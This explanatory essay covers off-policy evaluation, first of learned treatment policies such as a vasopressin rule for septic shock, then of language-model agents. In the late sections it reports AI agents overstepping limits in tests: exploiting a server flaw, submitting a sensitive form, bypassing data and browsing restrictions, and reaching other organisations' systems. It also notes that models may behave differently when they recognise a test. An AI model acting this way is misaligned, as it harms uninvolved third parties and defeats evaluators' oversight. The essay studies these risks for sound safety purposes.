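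Suppose a rule treats patients if any recent blood pressure reading was below 60. Half the patients had readings of 50 and 80, and the other half had two readings of 65. Doctors treat half of each group. Both groups average 65, so they look the same in a dataset that records only averages, even though a treated patient has a weight of 2 in the first group and 0 in the second.

If half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive, the rule, which treats the first kind of patient and not the second, could save everyone. This would happen if the first kind survive only with treatment and the second only without it. If the reverse were true, every patient would die under the rule, yet the released records would be identical. Adding the lowest reading to the release would distinguish these two cases.

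HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts that encourage people to walk, is a real example. A later version of the study used a threshold of fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. Lee and colleagues took 6,590 time points with minute-by-minute step counts, grouped the counts into longer intervals, and checked whether the grouped data still showed which side of the threshold each person was on. Depending on when the intervals started, 6.4% to 6.9% of the time points became ambiguous with five-minute intervals, and 33% to 51% with 30-minute intervals. Adding back the step total for the previous 40 minutes resolved every case.

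Choosing the right details to record can matter more than recording more of them. In tests on video recommendations, Lee and colleagues divided each released record into up to 64 categories. Categories based on what the compared policies would do narrowed the range of possible differences between those policies by a median of 93%, compared with 26% to 30% for random categories or ones based on user features.

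The drawback is that the data's owner has to know in advance which policies people will want to evaluate. The guarantee for the algorithm that chooses the categories also holds only if everyone who shares a released record had the same chance of each action. Software that recommends videos at random meets this condition, but doctors' decisions don't when they depend on details missing from the release.

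### Keeping the natural decision times

The preparation that worked best in the simulated trial was to leave the decision times alone. A semi-Markov decision process allows the time between decisions to vary. Fitted Q evaluation needs only a small change to its regression target:

$$y_k = r_k + \gamma^{\Delta t_k}\, \hat v(s_{k+1})$$

Here $\Delta t_k$ is the time from decision $k$ to the next one, and $r_k$ is the discounted reward collected in between. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted three learning algorithms in this way. In simulations with variable decision times, only the adapted versions learned the best policy. The researchers reported similar results on records of warfarin dosing, where the true values are unknown.

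Interpolation also kept the estimates accurate in the simulated trial, but its policies were trained as if a new decision would come every ten minutes. Such a policy might set a high insulin rate for a brief correction, and the patient could then stay on that rate for two hours.

A policy may also treat patients at different times than the doctors did. *Time After Time* (Wald, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) adapts fitted Q evaluation to this case. Suppose a patient received a dose at 3:00 and the target policy would have given it at 1:00. The record is valid for both policies up to 1:00, so the algorithm uses it until then, adds the earlier dose, and predicts the rest with the fitted model. If the recorded dose comes first, the algorithm leaves it out and predicts from that point. The steps are therefore shorter when treatment is more frequent.

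Wald and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients who needed treatment when a vital sign fell too low. In one test, the average treatment delay was five time units in the recorded data and half a unit under the target policy. The method's normalised error was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for fitted Q evaluation with regular steps. When the recorded and target policies were equally prompt, regular steps did slightly better, with an error of 0.20 against 0.22.

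The method still requires coverage and no hidden confounding, and both requirements now apply to when patients are treated as well as which treatment they get. It can't yet handle patients who leave a study before their outcome is known, and Wald and colleagues tested it only in simulations.

Hospital records pose another problem that the simulators avoid. The records show when a doctor changed a dose, but seldom when a doctor considered changing it and decided not to. An analyst who counts only the changes as decisions will miss the times when doctors chose to wait, and so can't tell how often doctors could have acted.

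## A vasopressin rule learned from records, compared with a randomised trial

Starting a drug is a simpler decision than adjusting its dose for days, so a policy for it should be easier to evaluate from records. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a policy for when to start vasopressin in septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor, and may then add vasopressin as a second. International guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine isn't raising the pressure enough, but they set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to do so, and practice varies widely.

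In October 2026, news outlets reported the result of a large randomised trial of earlier vasopressin. Starting earlier is the learned rule's main recommendation, but the trial didn't test the rule itself.

### What the rule recommends

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's shock into one-hour steps, and at each step the policy either starts vasopressin or waits. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score and lactate, a blood marker that rises in shock.

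The table compares the rule with the clinicians' decisions for the 10,217 external patients. Norepinephrine doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min).

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

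The biggest difference is in how many patients get vasopressin, which would be 8,884 under the rule and was 3,186 under the clinicians. The median start times therefore describe different groups of patients. In the Boston data, the rule's median start was an hour later than the clinicians'.

The reward may explain part of the rule's preference for vasopressin. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, point out that the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Repeated small rewards can therefore outweigh a death. Discounting adds to the problem, because at 0.99 per hour, a 20-point penalty at the end of 120 hours counts as only about 6 points in the first hour.

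According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two large trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the amount of norepinephrine patients need but did not find lower overall mortality. A policy trained on the OVISS reward could therefore learn to recommend vasopressin even if the drug saved no lives.

### The estimated benefit

Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value to be 31 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, but the interval, from −48 to 129, was too wide to show which was better.

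These points can't be converted into a number of lives saved. The difference for the mortality part of the reward alone was 29, more than the 20 points deducted for a death, so the figures must be on some other scale.

Care matched the rule at every step for only about 850 of the external patients, or 8%. The rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians started it in 2,362 patients, but the timing matched to the hour in only 338. Judging from the counts, in about 500 others the rule never recommended it and clinicians never started it. Those 850 patients are a much better basis for evaluation than the 25 in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis test, but they are still a small group.

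A second analysis used more of the data. The researchers recorded whether the clinicians' action matched the rule's in each hour, then related matching to death in hospital using a regression weighted to adjust for recorded differences between patients. The odds ratio was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died, and applying the odds ratio to that figure gives a mortality of about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients. This conversion is rough because the regression compares hours of care, not whole courses of treatment.

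Five fewer deaths per 100, a risk ratio of 0.88, would be a large benefit for a change in when to start an existing drug. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) from earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The OVISS estimate is just inside that interval, but they consider the benefit larger than expected and advise caution.

Murray and colleagues also criticise the three simple rules that Kalimouttou and colleagues compared with their learned rule. One started vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and another waited at least 12 hours. Mortality was higher when treatment matched any of the three. But all three start vasopressin late by current standards, so beating them doesn't show that a learned rule is better than a simple instruction to start early. Murray and colleagues suggest a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min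 as a fairer comparison.

### Could hidden factors explain it?

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46. The formula given earlier takes a risk ratio, and when an outcome is common, analysts often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90. Inverting it so that it exceeds 1 gives 1.11, and

$$E = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

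The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the interval nearest to no effect, gives about 1.27. A hidden factor with risk ratios of only 1.27 for both matching the rule and surviving could make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not show the source of each infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues add antibiotic treatment to the list. Any of these could plausibly have an effect of that size.

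*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), a much smaller study, probably has the same bias as the AI Clinician's comparison of doses and mortality. It covered 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it didn't. The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the first group never reached the threshold and never got vasopressin. Their care counted as following the protocol, and patients who need little norepinephrine are usually less ill. The association remained after adjustment for recorded severity, but de Nadal warns that confounding may still explain it.

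OVISS included two checks designed to detect confounding. The first tested whether treatment that matched the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It found no such link, but a hidden factor that makes patients more likely to die would increase deaths in both, so the study would probably pass this check however strong the confounding was.

The second tested whether patients did better when their care matched a rule of always starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. They didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that matching any rule for starting early is associated with survival. But starting at two hours could itself help or harm patients, so this isn't a clean test either.

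The result also depended on design choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove there is no benefit, and equal weights make survival count for even less in the reward, but two-hour steps are no less reasonable than one-hour steps.

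Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before anyone used the rule at the bedside. Romain Pirracchio, the senior researcher, made a stronger claim in HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, saying the results show that an individualised rule "can improve the outcome of patients with septic shock". But Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, argued in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

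### The randomised trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial that compared two thresholds for adding vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, all in the Intermountain Health system. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, depending on the strategy.

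Each hospital switched strategy every month, starting with one that a computer chose at random. A patient's assigned strategy therefore depended on the hospital and the month, not on how ill the patient looked to a doctor. This removes the confounding that OVISS could only try to adjust for. The trial enrolled every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock at these hospitals.

Doctors could ignore the assigned threshold, but the hospitals encouraged them to follow it with on-screen reminders and a default order set to that threshold. The main analysis grouped all patients by assigned strategy, regardless of the treatment they received, because regrouping them by actual treatment would bring back the confounding.

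Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that a trial with 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals found no benefit from earlier vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) adds that neither mortality nor other outcomes improved, and that the results appeared in *JAMA*. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes the trial to researchers at Intermountain Health. The institution, number of hospitals and question all match VASSPR, so this is almost certainly the same trial.

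### Whether the two results conflict

Peltan and colleagues expected 33% of patients in the higher-threshold group to die within 28 days. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 28.5%, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. But they expected that about 30% of patients would never need as much as 0.1 µg/kg/min, and neither threshold affects those patients' care. Applying the odds ratio only to the remaining patients gives a difference of about 3.5 points for the whole trial.

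The planned sample of 2,050 patients would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the trial had a similar chance of detecting a fall of about four points. The 95% interval for the difference in mortality should extend roughly three points either side of the estimate. If mortality was the same in both groups, the interval would exclude reductions of both 3.5 and 4.5 points. If mortality was two points lower with early vasopressin, the interval would run from a five-point reduction to a one-point increase, which includes both figures even though the benefit would not be significant. A report of "no benefit" therefore doesn't rule out the effect that OVISS implied.

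The evidence on kidneys is harder to reconcile. In OVISS, the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment were about half as high when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). If 12% of patients would otherwise need such treatment, this odds ratio would lower the figure to 6%, a change that would be hard to miss in a trial of nearly 4,000 patients. The trial's main secondary outcome was days alive without such treatment. Since outcomes other than mortality did not improve either, much of the OVISS association was probably not an effect of earlier vasopressin.

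SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes another analysis of records, in which patients who started vasopressin at 28 µg of norepinephrine per minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9. For a 70 kg patient, these doses are about 0.40 and 0.13 µg/kg/min, close to the trial's two thresholds. A doubling of the odds would have been obvious in the trial. In the same records, the time from the start of shock to the start of vasopressin made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for severity. This suggests that the patients who started at high doses died more often mainly because they were sicker, not because their doctors had waited too long.

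VASSPR is not a direct test of OVISS. The trial began in February 2024, more than a year before the OVISS paper appeared, and its designers had another reason to expect a benefit. In VASST, among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those who received vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who received only norepinephrine. However, VASST found no benefit overall, and such subgroup results often fail to replicate.

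The learned rule also considers more than the norepinephrine dose, including organ failure, lactate and the time since shock began. Such a rule can help even if starting early makes no difference on average. Suppose early vasopressin lowers mortality by five points in half the patients and raises it by five points in the other half. A trial would show no average difference, but a rule that picked out the first half would save 2.5 lives per 100 patients. This argument is weaker for OVISS, because its rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. The rule differs from usual care mostly in giving the drug to more patients, and at lower doses of norepinephrine.

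The trial may also have understated the effect of timing. If a quarter of the patients in each group got the other group's treatment, a true difference of 3.5 points would shrink to about 1.75. The groups also overlapped by design, because patients who needed only a little norepinephrine got the same care under either strategy. But the gap between the trial's thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4, was wider than the gap between the median doses in OVISS, 0.20 and 0.37, so the trial had a good chance of detecting any large benefit from simply starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose.

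The most likely explanation is that confounding and analysis choices produced most of the apparent benefit in OVISS, and that starting vasopressin earlier has little or no effect on survival. A useful individualised rule remains possible, but the trial provides no evidence for one. A hospital that had acted on the importance sampling result would have nearly tripled its use of vasopressin, and the best available evidence suggests that few if any patients would have lived longer as a result.

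To separate the explanations, researchers could use the OVISS records and methods to estimate the effect of a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.4, then compare that estimate with the trial's. If the estimate still showed a large benefit, the problem would be in the records or methods, not the difference between the two policies. *Effect of Early Adjunctive Vasopressin Initiation for Septic Shock Patients* uses records to imitate a trial in this way, but it compares starting within six hours with usual care, which is a different question from the one VASSPR answered.

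The other analysis would use the trial's own data, which Peltan and colleagues intend to share on request. Researchers could use each patient's condition at enrolment to determine whether the learned rule favours an early start, then compare the two strategies separately among patients for whom it does and those for whom it doesn't. Because patients in both groups were randomly assigned to a strategy, a benefit found only in the first group would support the rule.

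### Other learned policies tried on patients

Frost and colleagues' review showed that prospective tests of learned treatment policies are rare. Several of the best-known examples concern diabetes, where results appear within days. In a proof-of-concept trial from 2023, 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses recommended by a learned policy, and their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Glucose often falls when people in hospital receive closely supervised insulin, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the policy chose better doses than doctors would have.

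Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two later examples. One is a system that advises people who inject insulin several times a day, which its developers tested in simulation and on patients. The other is REINFORCE, a trial that used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication. Neither is much evidence of how well a policy for septic shock would work, because choosing a message or adjusting a routine insulin dose carries less immediate risk, and researchers can measure each person's response repeatedly.

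Most policies for intensive care lack even this kind of evidence. VentPilot, an October 2026 learned policy for mechanical ventilation, still has only retrospective support. Showing that such a policy saves lives would need a trial about as large as VASSPR, or larger if the policy differed only slightly from what doctors already do.

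## Judging agents before deployment

No hospital can run a trial the size of VASSPR for every policy learned from its records. Offline estimates can help it choose which few to try. They can justify rejecting a candidate, ranking the rest, and starting a small trial in which doctors can overrule the policy, but not putting a policy in charge of patients.

The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the evidence for deploying a policy should be. In medicine, adopting a bad policy can kill patients, but they keep their current care if a good one is rejected.

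| Next step | Evidence to demand | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the candidate | Overlap report, count of hazardous recommendations | Important recommendations rest on a handful of records |
| Put it high on a shortlist | Effective sample size, several estimators | The order changes with the estimator |
| Run it silently | Score on unused records, sensitivity bounds | Plausible hidden confounding could explain the gain |
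| Start a supervised trial | Results of the silent run | Clinicians often have good reasons to disagree with it |
| Extend its use | Randomised comparison | The results cross a limit set in advance |

The overlap report should focus on decisions where the policy departs from current practice. It should state how many records of the recommended action exist for these decisions, the average importance weight, and how the patients whose care matched the policy differ from the rest. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis test, such a report would have shown 25 matching patients with unusually short stays.

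The estimators being compared should rely on different assumptions. If fitted Q evaluation and weighted importance sampling agree, the result is less likely to come from a bad outcome model or a few enormous weights. Their agreement is no evidence against hidden confounding, which can bias both estimates in the same direction.

### Keeping the old policy unless a bound beats it

A safe policy improvement test adopts the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its gain is above zero:

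$$\hat\Delta - z\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta) > 0, \qquad \Delta = V(\pi_e) - V(\pi_b)$$

With $z = 1.645$ and roughly normal errors, a policy that is no better than the old one passes at most about 5% of the time.

In the original worked example, treating everyone would raise survival by four percentage points. With 1,000 patients, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the policy passes about 96% of the time. With 200 patients, the standard error is 2.7 points and the policy passes only 44% of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is bad.

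A related method, baseline bootstrapping, copies the old policy wherever the logged data contain too few examples of the new action. This makes any remaining gain over the old policy easier to estimate but limits its size.

Neither method protects against hidden confounding, so a policy of treating no one still passes the test when severity is missing from the logged data. The learned vasopressin rule would have passed too, although the later trial found no benefit from its main recommendation. A hospital can make the test stricter by requiring the gain to hold under an assumed amount of hidden confounding, but somebody has to choose that amount.

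### Silent running

In silent running, the policy receives live data and logs its recommendations, but nobody sees them in time to act on them. This can expose problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a blood result timestamped 9:00 in the database may not have reached the ward until 10:00. A policy that relied on that result will fail visibly when it has to run at 9:00.

Silent running also lets the hospital recover some of the reasons for doctors' decisions that are missing from the records. When a doctor's decision differs from the policy's recommendation, a researcher can ask the doctor why soon afterwards. The reason may be a tumour or a family's wishes.

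During silent running, patients still get the doctors' treatment, so evaluators learn nothing about how those patients would have fared under the policy. Silent running also tests the policy only in situations that the doctors' decisions produced. In a long stay, the doctors' treatment will usually differ from the policy's recommendations at some point, and its later recommendations are then for a patient it would already have treated differently.

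If the policy makes no hazardous recommendation in 3,000 independent decisions, its hazard rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the 95% upper bound).

### Randomised rollout with a stopping rule

The next stage is to assign some patients to the policy at random, let doctors overrule it, and compare the groups as assigned, even where doctors didn't follow the policy. A first trial with 100 patients in each group would estimate the difference in survival with a standard error of about six percentage points. It couldn't confirm a four-point gain, but it would usually detect a 20-point fall, and it would show how often doctors follow the advice. An 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain from 73.5% survival would require about 1,800 patients in each group.

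The team has to write the stopping rule before the rollout starts, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a policy makes no difference, a team that tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Testing at about 1.6% each time brings the total back to 5%. A team may reasonably accept more false alarms for harm than for benefit, since stopping a harmless policy only loses time.

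Steier describes another kind of limit, called a policy certificate. It is a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one, and it is updated after every episode. The policy goes into use only if the bound is below a chosen tolerance. Because the bound depends on assumptions about the process, it complements a comparison of actual outcomes but can't replace one.

A randomised rollout also improves later offline evaluations. It produces records in which the probability of being assigned to each policy is known, so evaluators don't have to judge the next candidate entirely on decisions that doctors made for unrecorded reasons.

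### Why long responses defeat importance weights

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the results before choosing again. The state is the model's entire input, and the action is the text it produces. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text.

Developers can log the exact probabilities with which an agent chose its actions, which hospitals can't do for their doctors. If they also log the full input, the agent can't have acted on unrecorded information, so that source of confounding is gone. It returns if the log omits part of the input, such as hidden instructions. Comparisons between agents can also be confounded, for instance if a company sends harder requests to its stronger model and doesn't record their difficulty.

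Length is a much bigger obstacle. The importance weight of a response is the product of one probability ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum. Suppose the log-ratios vary independently with a variance of 0.01, which means that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. Over 1,000 tokens the variance adds up to 10. The weights are then roughly lognormal, and

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx e^{-10} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}$$

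An effective sample size of 100 would require about 2.2 million logged responses. With the same two models and 100-token responses, the effective sample size would be 37% of the number of logged responses. Agents often produce many thousands of tokens per task.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose a way to avoid these weights when the new model can safely generate responses but people have rated only the old model's. A second language model acts as judge and scores both sets. The human ratings reveal the judge's errors on the old responses, and the method uses those errors to correct its scores on the new ones:

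$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $g$ the human rating, $z_i$ an old prompt-response pair, and $\tilde z_j$ a new one. A doubly robust estimator would set the weights $w_i$ from probability ratios. With long responses, nearly all of these ratios are close to zero, so the correction usually vanishes and the estimate depends only on the judge's scores. OTROPE instead sets the weights by similarity of meaning. In its basic form, it corrects the judge's score for each new response using the judge's error on the most similar old response.

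Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 15 points and short ones by 5. A fifth of the old model's answers are long, compared with four-fifths of the new model's. If the judge gives the new model 80%, subtracting the judge's average error on the old model's answers, 7 points, gives 73%. Weighting the errors by the new model's share of long and short answers raises the correction to 13 points and gives the correct figure, 67%.

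In a simulation with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated responses, Xiang and colleagues found that their method had the lowest error of those tested as the two models became more different. The method still needs coverage, because if the new model writes a kind of answer that the old one never wrote, the nearest match may be a poor one. Similar wording can also hide an important difference. The software that measures similarity may give "delete the backup" and "do not delete the backup" a high similarity score.

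### Replaying conversations with a new model

The simplest way to use an agent's logs is to replay them. The developer gives the new agent the recorded input up to some point and looks at what it does next. If a grader can recognise misbehaviour from that response alone, the developer doesn't need to estimate what would have happened afterwards.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether logged conversations can be used to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. They ran the test at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed the old model's last response, had the new model write a replacement, and used another model to grade it for up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they compared the predicted rates with the rates in real use.

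Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also gave a prediction. The usual test got the direction right in seven. The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, replay was closer in 8.

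The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors arose mainly because the replay software differed from the software that served real users. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

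Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than tests that developers write themselves. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the tested policy would not be the deployed one. A detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

### When the new agent makes a new call

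Replay works for one response but fails over a longer task. Suppose the old agent fixed a billing error by opening a file, and the log contains the file's contents. If the new agent queries the customer database instead, the log doesn't contain the database's reply. The log lacks coverage of that query, and a larger log of the old agent's work won't help if that agent never makes such queries.

If replay stops whenever the new agent's call differs from the old one's, few long tasks can be replayed to the end. With a 95% chance of a match at each step, only 8% of 50-call tasks can be, and those are probably the routine ones. Even when the calls match, the logged reply may be wrong if an earlier action changed a file.

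The alternative is to have another model write the missing reply. That model is an outcome model and has all the same faults. It may report that a command succeeded when the real server would have rejected it, and the agent's next steps will then follow from an event that couldn't have happened. If 2% of simulated replies contain an important error and the errors are independent, about 87% of 100-call tasks contain at least one.

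Williams and colleagues tried to improve such simulated replies using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

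That is a large improvement in plausibility, but a plausible reply can still be false. The researchers had also tuned the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge over eight rounds. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave more reassuring evidence, because the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. But when a new agent takes a very different route, which is the case that most needs testing, the original session is less help to the simulator.

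### World models for agents and robots

A world model learns how an environment responds to actions, so a new agent can act inside the model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained one on logs from software agents that answer questions, shop online, or do simulated science experiments and household tasks. The model predicts a compressed version of the next observation, the agent responds, and the two take turns until the task ends.

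The ranking of agents from off-policy evaluation was compared with their ranking in real runs. The logged and tested agents differed so much that the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under the two could reach about $10^{15}$. The table shows rank correlations averaged over six comparisons.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
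| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | −0.61 |

The score for weighted importance sampling is misleading, because some of its high correlations came from weights too small for the computer to represent.

The world model's result is promising but comes from an easy test. Five of the six comparisons each ranked only five policies, all versions of one agent, which differed in whether they took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. A developer could guess most of that order without any data. The 95% intervals for the correlations are also wide, and one runs from −0.91 to 1. The sixth comparison mixed versions of two agents and gave a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1. These results don't show that the method can choose between two competent agents or estimate how often either would succeed.

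The method also steers the simulated environment towards observations after which the tested agent's own actions are likely, whereas a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on how well the next page suits the agent. In an exact calculation, dividing by the old agent's probabilities would make this steering factor average to 1 and drop out, but Liu and colleagues omit that division because those probabilities are usually unknown. The steering seems to help with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run, but it is still a reason to distrust the predicted success rates.

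Robot developers have a similar problem. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Its running example includes a gripper that closes without securing a cup. A world model that predicts camera images could easily show the cup rising with the gripper, and so count a failed grasp as a success. To validate such a model, developers would have to rank several policies in it, run each on a real robot, and compare the two rankings.

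Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied value functions in *Robo-ValueRL*, using 240 hours of recorded robot data. They checked whether each function gave higher values to later stages of a task and could tell good actions from bad ones. Robots trained with the functions that did better on these checks also performed better in reality. The final system inserted computer chips successfully 86% of the time, but it had also learned from real attempts, and the study used more than 3,000 of these in all. The result supports using such checks to decide what data to learn from, but it doesn't show that a value function can replace real attempts.

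### The harms of live testing

Testing an agent on real systems avoids simulated replies, but the test itself can do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

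*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

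Turning off internet access is not always enough, because the test environment can be set up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

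These incidents are a strong argument against starting with live tests. The people affected had not agreed to take part, unlike the hospitals in a planned trial, and nobody was watching their systems for harm. But logged data can still be a poor guide to such incidents, because an older agent's log may contain no example of the actions that caused them. If the simulator doesn't contain those actions either, an estimator can't account for them.

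A sealed copy of the environment is a better place to look for misbehaviour first. An agent that misbehaves in 9 out of 43 runs has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 20 sealed runs, provided that it acts the same way there. Testers should confirm the isolation themselves before the first run. Live use can then begin with few permissions, human approval for anything irreversible, and a rule that stops the rollout at the first unsanctioned action. The new agent can also run silently, proposing its next action on live requests while the old agent does the work, although the comparison ends once their choices differ.

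### Where offline evidence should decide

Offline evidence can settle minor choices when software made the logged decisions at random, the horizon is short and the new policy chooses only actions that appear in the logs. For example, a shop can use it to decide how to order its home page, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Replaying logged requests also provides the best available evidence before release about common misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single response, because the requests came from real users.

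Developers should not use replay to decide whether to give an agent a new tool or permission. The old agent could not use it, so the log contains none of the actions that matter most. Replay also cannot rule out rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but would be expected ten times in 100 million real ones. OpenAI itself considers targeted tests better than replay for rare, severe risks.

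For treatments that doctors adjust repeatedly, a high offline estimate should also lead only to the next stage of testing. If a trial is impossible, for instance because the disease is too rare, the records may be the only evidence about the policy. Doctors can still use the records to find and reject dangerous recommendations, but the hospital should keep its current practice as the default.
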